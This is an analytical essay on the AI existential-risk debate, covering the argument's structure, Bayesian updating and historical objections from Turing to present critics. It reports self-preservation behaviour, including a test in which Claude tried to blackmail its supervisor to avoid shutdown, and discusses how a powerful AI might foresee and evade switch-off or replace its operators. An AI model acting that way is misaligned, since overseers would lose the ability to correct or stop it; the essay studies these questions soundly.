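# Why objections to AI existential risk persist, and how people change their minds

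## The argument for AI risk, the standing objections, and how evidence should change a belief

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The debate over it became much more prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but the debate and most of the positions in it are far older. Sceptics think such a catastrophe is very unlikely, whatever they think of AI's abilities. The concerned give it a substantial probability, typically several per cent or more.

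Critics have raised much the same objections since the 1950s, even though AI has changed greatly. The critics may be stubborn, or the changes in AI may not bear on the claims they dispute. To tell which, we need to know what claim each objection denies and how much a given piece of evidence should change the belief of someone who denies it.

### The argument in two steps

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument for AI risk to two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Most people worried about AI risk would add "probably" to the second premise. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. Under the paper's definition, humanity fails to survive if it dies out, if its numbers collapse over thousands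 of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. AI rule that leaves people a good deal of personal freedom does not count. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) counts only extinction, so probabilities from the two papers are not directly comparable.

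Support for the first step comes partly from AI's record. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's accuracy improves predictably as developers use more computing power on it. Progress could also accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in AI's ability speeds up the next once AI is about as good as people at AI research. That could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But Cappelen and colleagues don't think the argument needs superintelligence. Millions of systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons.

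*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a compact version of the second step. In this version, people will build agents, systems that pursue goals on their own, without working out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. People will select these agents for competence, so the agents will end up controlling the future. Swoboda and colleagues give the usual explanation for why the goals would clash. It is hard to specify what one really wants, as the story of King Midas illustrates. Some aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are also useful for almost any goal, so even an AI with a mundane objective would have a reason to resist being switched off.

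AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden coup. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slower route, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

### Four ways for the argument to fail

Cappelen and colleagues reverse the argument by asking how humanity might survive. The first step fails if technical barriers stop scientific progress (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason (oversight). Most of the familiar objections depend on one of these four possibilities.

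*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a careful technical case against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that the claim's defenders assume growth rates they never support. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that machine intelligence would double every 18 months, in line with past gains in hardware and software. Thorstad answers that over fifty years better hardware has produced diminishing gains in intelligence. This is a good objection to an intelligence explosion but a much weaker one to the first step of the argument for AI risk, because slow improvement over two centuries would still produce highly capable AI. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that narrower obstacles, such as a shortage of human text to train on, may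 matter for decades but hardly for millennia. Their reply, however, relies on a forecast about the next thousand years, which evidence available today can do little to confirm.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's objection relies on a cultural plateau. Swoboda and colleagues quote his 2019 advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer: "don't build one". In *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, the campaign group PauseAI lists a milder objection, that regulation will restrain harmful uses, and replies that regulation tends to lag behind technology. The deeper difficulty is that each developer gains by continuing while everyone bears the risk, and one country's ban doesn't stop its rivals. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are among the likelier triggers for a ban, because a disaster can convince governments and give them something obvious to agree on. Precedents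 are mixed: the Hindenburg fire ended the use of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger. If accidents do lead to bans, safety work that prevents small accidents also makes a ban less likely.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, expected superintelligent AI to be aligned. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe such a system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everybody. Cappelen and colleagues grant that humanity could survive if AI were merely indifferent to us. But they argue that an indifferent AI would still seek energy and chips and might resist control. If it simply flew off into space, its makers would go back to work on an AI they could use. Rory Svarc, one of their critics, objects that there is a large gap between conflict and destruction, as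 the history of nation-states shows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly equal power. They add that their argument is meant to lower the estimated probability that alignment will succeed, not to prove that it will fail.

The standard example of the oversight objection comes from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He suggested that people would then turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues object that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion, so it would have foreseen the attempt to turn it off. By 2023 Schmidt was himself calling AI an existential risk, mainly through malicious use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a more developed version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay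 for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect its economic effects to take decades. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that developers will have a long period between a powerless AI and one that could conquer the world in which to find and fix faults, as happened with cars and planes.

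Cappelen and colleagues respond that every safety method has some weak link, and small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year comes to about 63% over a thousand years. That calculation assumes the yearly risk never falls, which believers in gradual repair deny. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never passes 2%. Whether safety improves faster than danger grows is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety and danger to alternate in the lead, with a chance of disaster each time danger is ahead.

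The four routes work like slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Hence the calculation:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each factor is the probability that a layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. A ninefold difference in the chance given to each layer therefore changes the result by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a probability of at least 5% is hard to avoid. To get below 5%, a person who is 80% sure of some plateau must still be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if there is no plateau.

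The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that this method can overestimate the risk because the list of survival stories may be incomplete. It may omit, for example, the possibility that several superhuman AIs hold one another in check. In their reply to critics, the three philosophers accept that their number is an upper bound, though they doubt it is far off. Dung suggests combining it with more direct models of catastrophe, which may underestimate the risk. Some of the disagreement over the final figure therefore comes from whether people start by listing ways to survive or ways a catastrophe could happen.

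### Objections to the debate itself

Other critics object to the debate itself rather than to either step of the argument. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of all-powerful machines spurs nations to compete, weakens the case for regulating tech firms and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. All of that could be true whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%. These claims are about the effects of the debate, and people can test them separately from the risk.

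Swoboda and colleagues take the supposed effects one at a time and find little support for them. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The paper is not disinterested, since one of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Better evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about existential threats, others read headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about present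 harms, which participants rated higher than existential threats throughout, both on AI's capability to cause them and on their likelihood. In the second experiment, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

That is fairly strong evidence about what the public worries about just after reading five headlines. It is weak evidence about how ministers spend their time or where research money goes, which were closer to *Nature*'s complaint. *Nature and the machines* responds differently, faulting the editorial for never considering the consequences of being wrong.

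Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much about the risk for their estimates to be trusted. The Cosmos Institute notes in *Not Even Wrong* that their estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, range from 0 to 99%. We would doubt cardiologists who disagreed that much over the same scans. The objection is right about anyone who treats such an estimate as a measurement. But the multiplication above shows how reasonable people can reach estimates that differ by a factor of thousands, and a person's estimate is still useful for checking whether their beliefs are consistent with each other.

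The charge of unfalsifiability is more serious. On the site of their company, Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Mechanize's critics say the company's work will destroy the world. Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and none about the systems that come before it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker's homemade cookies might be a plot to poison the office. Probability theory has a rule for how much a chatbot's friendliness should count as evidence about its motives.

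### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. An update is the change they make in response to it. Bayes' rule fixes how large the update should be, and it is easiest to use with odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

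odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 changes nothing. Anything below 1 counts against the claim.

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 20%, and both accept a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each should then multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic's odds go from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, which is a probability of about 1%. The concerned person's odds go from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4, which is about 71%. Both have updated correctly, even though the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70, and an onlooker might think the sceptic underreacted and the concerned person overreacted.

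If more evidence of the same strength keeps arriving, the gap widens further before it closes:

| Pieces of evidence accepted | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 71.4% | 70.4 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 96.2% | 87.1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.6% | 49.6 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.96% | 9.0 |

So two perfect reasoners can look badly polarised halfway through a dispute. The table assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others once we know whether the claim is true, but this assumption is often wrong in practice. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* pointed out that the arguments listed there overlap, so nobody should multiply their ratios as if they were independent.

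In real disputes, people consider the same evidence but disagree about its likelihood ratio. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid a shutdown. Cappelen and colleagues, answering Svarc, count this among the signs that alignment remains an open problem. Yudkowsky and Soares list similar incidents and say they are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues see the incidents on that list as rare and recognisably human misbehaviour, so they count them as evidence against alien drives.

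The rule does limit how each side can use chatbot behavior as evidence. If the theory makes friendly and hostile chatbots exactly as probable as its rival does, the ratio is 1 in both cases and neither observation favors either theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently hold that friendly talk proves little. But if a blackmail attempt raises the odds of their theory, a test in which the model could have attempted blackmail and didn't must lower them, if only slightly.

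Choosing a prior is also difficult. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum essay, argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. Taken literally, this would mean that no evidence could change the estimate, since zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero. A prior close to zero is more sensible, but how close depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a person uses to estimate a new one. Anyone who checks the record of human extinctions will find none, because an extinction would leave no one to check. The record of species that met a more capable competitor is less reassuring, and it isn't obvious which record is the right one to use.

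### What evidence about capability can test

Progress in AI is direct evidence about the first step. If a model does something that believers in a technical plateau said was out of reach, the plateau becomes less likely, and someone whose scepticism rested on it should become much less sceptical. For the second step, the same result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a model that solves harder problems is about as likely to appear whether or not future powerful AI turns out to be hostile.

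Two sceptics can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and still be right to respond very differently to the same evidence. The first might think extremely powerful AI has a 0.2% chance of ever existing, and a 50% chance of destroying humanity if it does. The second might give it a 50% chance of existing and a 0.2% chance of destroying humanity if it does. If AI progress becomes so obvious that both raise the chance of powerful AI existing to 95%, the first sceptic's estimate of catastrophe should rise to 47.5%, but the second's should rise only to 0.19%. An observer therefore needs to know how a sceptic reached their estimate before judging whether they are wrong to leave it almost unchanged.

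The distinction seems to match how people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. Claims about present facts made up nearly 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. The paper's comparison of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy found that they agreed on the current state of the technology. They disagreed about questions that a new benchmark record does not settle, such as whether capability will arrive gradually and whether its failures will be recoverable.

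Progress in AI capabilities still bears weakly on the second step, because more capable systems give researchers more to examine, including whether models scheme in tests or only pretend to accept new values. Oversight is less likely to work if capabilities advance faster than the methods for monitoring them, but developers may also use capable AI to check other AI, which would help. We can't easily tell in advance which effect is larger, which is a reason to expect honest people to interpret the same progress differently.

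### Three reasons an objection may not move

When someone repeats in 2026 an objection they made ten years earlier, the evidence since then may not bear on it. Test scores, for example, don't bear on Mitchell's view about the values of a superintelligent system. A reader can check this by asking which of the four layers the objection relies on and whether anything about that layer has changed.

A second possibility is that the person has a strong prior. The evidence does bear on the objection and the person does move, but from such a low starting point that nobody notices. The sceptic who went from 0.1% to 1% still thinks catastrophe very unlikely and will keep saying so in much the same words. The change is easier to see as a roughly tenfold rise in the odds than as a rise of 0.9 percentage points. It also helps if the person said beforehand what would change their mind. But Koçak and colleagues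 note that forecasters and experts who spent months in structured argument over AI risk still converged little.

The remaining explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people reason partly toward the conclusion they want, not only toward an accurate one. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory, but it is hard to demonstrate in any one person. Having an interest in the outcome proves little, because nearly everyone in this debate has one. Companies sell AI, campaigners raise money to slow it, and academics on both sides have reputations that depend on old predictions. A better sign is that the likelihood ratio a person assigns to evidence depends on whether the evidence is welcome, as when someone dismisses an alarming experiment as artificial and then accepts an equally artificial reassuring one.

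Another sign is that someone's objection changes but their overall risk estimate doesn't. Someone who gave each of the four layers an even chance of holding, and then stops expecting a technical plateau, should go from 6.25% to 12.5%. An optimist who gave each layer a 90% chance should go from 0.01% to 0.1%, a tenfold rise. A sceptic who drops the plateau, turns to oversight and reports the same figure should explain why they now think oversight is more reliable. People who are concerned about AI risk should likewise explain why their estimate hasn't fallen if alignment goes better than they expected.

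It is easy to accuse the other side of bad motives, and people can do so without enough evidence. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the sceptics are wrong. They promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but a few pages later they write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

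## Objections raised between 1950 and 1965, and their present forms

People were accusing AI sceptics of wishful thinking before the field had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing answered nine objections to the idea that a machine could think. One of them, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe they can't exist.

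Turing and his opponents were arguing about whether a digital computer could do well in his "imitation game", not about risk. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Refuting all nine objections would support at most the first step of the argument for AI risk, that AI will become extremely powerful, and would leave open what such an AI would do.

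### What Turing's critics denied

Turing thought the heads-in-the-sand objection affected most people who considered the question, though few would state it openly. He expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, who value the power of thought more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

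This is an early description of motivated reasoning, but as is usual with such explanations, Turing had almost no evidence about anyone's motives. Motivated reasoning could also make people too worried. Someone who prizes intelligence above everything may overrate what a more intelligent machine could do to them.

In the "arguments from various disabilities", people grant that machines may do everything you mention but claim that no one will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noted that people rarely supported these claims, and guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless for anything beyond one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children, most of whom conclude that everybody speaks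 English and that it is silly to learn French.

These disabilities differ in what they imply about risk. A machine that can't learn from experience isn't much of a threat, but one that learns well and can't be kind or tell right from wrong is close to what people worried about AI fear. The claim that machines can't be kind or moral, first raised as an objection to machine thought, can therefore serve as a premise in the argument for risk. Melanie Mitchell is confident that a superintelligent system would care about human values, but she can be right only if Turing's critics were wrong about kindness as well as learning.

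The objection from consciousness came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, taken to its extreme, this standard would stop us from knowing that other people think. He noted that we accept good answers in an oral examination as evidence of understanding, and he imagined a machine defending the phrase "summer's day" in its own sonnet. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but did not think we had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think. The mystery matters even less to whether a machine is dangerous, because one that designs a lethal virus is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

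Another of the nine objections comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing thought this was reasonable given the evidence she had. But machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out in advance what they would do. He thought people who later made Lovelace's objection assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict new answers by studying the old ones.

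Turing also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is roughly the position of people who train neural networks today. This weakens Lovelace's claim that machines originate nothing, but a maker who can't predict what a machine will do also has less control over it than she assumed.

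*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He inferred this from the machines' ability alone, without addressing what they would be trying to do.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

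Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he complained that people dismissed the dangers of machines on the ground that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. His own argument had three premises:

1. Machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations. IBM's checkers program adjusted its strategy by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it.
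2. Machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing. Its operators could in theory correct a machine but learn too late that they needed to.
3. A machine pursues the purpose people actually gave it, which may be only a "colorful imitation" of the one they meant.

Wiener argued that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure we gave it the right purpose. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realizes he should have stopped it. His more serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the expense of the nation's survival.

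Wiener argued that an off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his body. He also drew an analogy with slavery, arguing that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. This analogy is weaker, because a human slave has interests of his own before anyone enslaves him, and it isn't obvious that a machine would.

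The man who had programmed the checkers machine was Arthur Samuel, and he replied in *Science* that September. The core of the reply, as extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, also has three premises:

1. A machine has no will, and apart from malfunctions nothing comes out of it that nobody put in.
2. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.
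3. It does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.

To believe otherwise, Samuel wrote, is to believe in magic or to think that human will is an illusion.

Wiener's factory can still go bankrupt even if all of Samuel's premises are true. The factory has no will, and it goes bankrupt by following flawed instructions exactly. Samuel's premises also don't concern speed. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of the Manchester program in the sense that its instructions determined every answer, but that didn't help anyone predict the answers.

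The "subsidiary intentions" in Samuel's reply leave room for much of the modern argument for risk. If staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, then a machine could derive both from a harmless instruction without any will of its own. Samuel does rebut the idea that a machine would spontaneously develop a wish to rule, a rebuttal that Wiener's talk of slaves and masters invited. Samuel's reference to rules that the programmer specified also fits modern systems poorly. Programmers in 1960 wrote the rules themselves, whereas the developers of a modern neural network choose a training procedure, and most of the resulting behaviour comes from the data.

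Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when he commented on a paper that Wiener had published in 1952. Wiener was much calmer about machines then than he later became, and wrote that their dangers were not those of an independent will but of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) explained that this calm depended on a belief that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. He acknowledged that the gap had since narrowed, but thought Wiener's conclusion "still valid". He called Wiener's later worry an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified".

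Samuel kept his conclusion as the original reason for calm weakened, but he had a separate reason, that machines have no will, and faster chips don't affect that. His appeal to twenty years without a catastrophe is weaker. By 1981 nobody had built the kind of machine Wiener most feared, so both men should have expected those years to pass safely. Wiener had also expected trouble from ordinary automation, however, so the lack of a well-known disaster like the one in his bottle-factory example counts slightly in Samuel's favour.

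Wiener seems to have changed his mind for a good reason. Between his two papers, programs appeared that could learn to beat their programmers, which was evidence against the limits he had assumed in 1952.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that later became central to the debate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed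 to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never exceeds two units, however many redesigns follow. If each redesign instead adds 10% more than the one before, the total grows without limit. Good's definition guarantees that the machine can improve on human designs, but it does not determine which of these series the gains will follow. Thorstad's objection about diminishing returns applies here. The condition about docility still applies in either case, because even a machine that could never improve itself would already far surpass everyone trying to control it.

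Good did not oppose the technology. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his opening claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and his failed forecast that one would probably arrive within the twentieth century. The page leaves out his condition that the machine be docile, which makes him sound far more relaxed than he was. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

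Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. But the general fear was familiar. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) described humanity as haunted by the idea that its own devices might destroy it. His first example was the sorcerer's apprentice, a story Wiener had also used.

### The objections in 2025 and 2026

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes an argument close to Lovelace's. Häggström (2026) quotes it at length in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, from a video by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where both are researchers. Hattiangadi argues that the "doomer scenario" requires AI to become smarter than us, and that people who expect this by 2030 are relying on recursive self-improvement. She objects that nobody can specify the operations a machine would have to carry out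 to build a smarter machine, since anyone who could would have built one already. She concludes that the scenario is speculative and gives us no rational basis for concern.

Häggström replies that this argument would rule out concern about any technology that doesn't exist yet, because nothing in it is specific to AI. It would also undermine economists' forecasts of growth, which depend mainly on new technology. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified and the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons had no rational basis.

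Häggström is right about the argument as stated, but his example doesn't show that superintelligence is likely by 2030. He chose it knowing how it turned out, and many speculative technologies never arrived. Hattiangadi's point also still holds in a narrower form, which is that people who can't describe how something will happen shouldn't be very confident about when it will.

In 1950, Turing identified another problem with her argument, which is that developers don't have to specify the operations of an intelligent machine if they can train it instead. Evolution produced human intelligence without specifying anything. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the first such machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry". He admitted that he didn't know what principles later machines would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design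 them, and asked "who am I to guess".

Jerry Kaplan, who earned a PhD in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, raises an objection closer to those of Jefferson and Samuel. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the public has come to fear that AI systems will "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He called this "complete and absolute nonsense". He does worry about cybersecurity and product liability, and he treats AI agents as a different matter from chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite.

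This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects machines to rebel out of resentment. But Wiener's argument, like his bottle factory example, doesn't require machines to feel resentment or come alive. To answer him, a sceptic has to explain why people will give powerful systems the right purposes or notice in time that they haven't.

Many sceptics say that people will notice a problem in time. In 1960, Wiener argued against the belief that people can always step in and change what a machine is doing. Swoboda and colleagues examine the modern version of this belief as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". They answer that a superintelligence would have foreseen the attempt to switch it off. Good gave a similar answer in 1970, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, when he described how a machine might recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and then replace them with robots.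 Both answers assume a machine that can already outwit its operators, so they are much less effective against sceptics who expect people to find and fix the faults in weaker systems first.

| Objection or diagnosis, 1950–65 | Statement from 2025 or 2026 | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can do only what we know how to order (Lovelace, in Turing) | Nobody can specify how to build a smarter machine (Hattiangadi, in Häggström) | Whether AI becomes extremely powerful |
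| A machine has no feelings (Jefferson) and no will (Samuel) | Fear that AI will "come alive" and rise up is nonsense (Kaplan, in Lehmann) | Whether its goals lead to conflict |
| People can always interfere with a machine (the belief Wiener rejected) | There will be checkpoints for intervention (the argument Swoboda and colleagues examine) | Whether oversight works |
| Machines can't be kind or tell right from wrong (a disability in Turing's list) | AI will have "alien drives" (Yudkowsky and Soares, who are concerned) | Whether alignment works |
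| People disbelieve in thinking machines because the idea is dreadful (Turing's diagnosis) | People in the debate "all have different interests" (Kaplan, in Lehmann) | People's motives, not the risk |

The earlier objections match their present forms only loosely. Lovelace was describing one unfinished machine, while Hattiangadi is criticising a forecast. In the last two rows, the opposite side now makes the claim. People concerned about AI risk rely on a supposed disability of machines, and a sceptic raises questions about motives.

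### Objections that disappeared

Some of the old objections have almost disappeared from the debate about risk. One is the argument from extrasensory perception. Turing believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming" and worried that a human telepath could beat a computer in the imitation game by guessing cards. He proposed putting the players in a telepathy-proof room. The objection faded after later researchers couldn't reproduce the evidence.

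Machines can now do several of the things they were supposedly unable to do, such as learn from experience and use words properly. Turing's critics also claimed that machines could not make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose a computer by its perfect arithmetic. Turing answered that a well-programmed machine would make errors on purpose. Critics of chatbots now have the opposite complaint, that they make too many mistakes.

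Other objections lost their relevance when the question changed from whether machines could think to whether they could be dangerous. The theological objection was that God gives souls only to people, but a machine without a soul could still run a weapons system. The mathematical objection relied on results such as Gödel's theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing replied that nobody had shown humans to be free of similar limits. The reply can be simpler when the question is risk, because a machine doesn't need to answer every question to be better than people at the ones that matter in a conflict.

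So the sceptical case has changed in response to evidence, at least in part. This doesn't show that individual sceptics changed their minds, since a new generation may never have taken up the objections that failed. Sceptics have also added new objections, such as the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It has no counterpart among Turing's nine objections or in Samuel's reply, and it would have made little sense before AI was doing enough harm to need attention.

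### The case for risk is just as old

Muehlhauser's timeline begins in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and proposed destroying all of them. In a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots ordered to protect people from harm end up controlling every part of human life, an example of Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose. Cade's 1966 book described rival nations handing control to intelligent machines for fear of falling behind. In Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel, a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret. By 1993, when the timeline ends, most of the modern argument was in place.

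Muehlhauser was looking for early versions of ideas he already knew, which makes the history look more continuous than it was. Matching old objections to new ones has the same effect. Still, both sides have kept much of their case for over sixty years, and this stability alone doesn't show that either reasoned badly. Arguments about purposes, speed and control are general enough to apply to a checkers program or a neural network, so we should expect them to persist as machines change.

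The age of these arguments limits what either side can claim as support. A concerned person can consistently accept Wiener's view that powerful machines would be dangerous and treat recent progress as evidence only that they are coming soon. Likewise, the hardware progress Samuel described in 1981 gave no new support to his view that a machine has no will of its own.

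## The record of AI forecasts since the 1950s

Dated forecasts about AI are easier to check than arguments about what a machine would want. Many have been wrong, and sceptics often cite these failures as a reason to discount new forecasts and the warnings that come with them. Whether that is fair depends on who made the failed forecasts, what they predicted and what they based it on.

### The predictions of Simon and Newell

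In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, his partner on a program that found proofs of theorems. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. The lecture was published in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

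None of this had clearly happened by 1967. Chess took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. A program at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. The Riemann hypothesis clearly qualifies, and a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with Claude in November 2026, as Williams (2026) describes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The music prediction has no agreed date because its wording leaves open which critics have to be convinced. The psychology prediction still hasn't come true.

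In the emails in Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. Computers did eventually do much of what he predicted, but he had said it would happen within ten years. A forecaster who gets credit for the direction of a forecast should lose some for missing the date by three decades. Like some sceptics, Simon held on to his conclusion after the evidence had gone against part of it.

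### The optimism of the 1960s, and Lighthill

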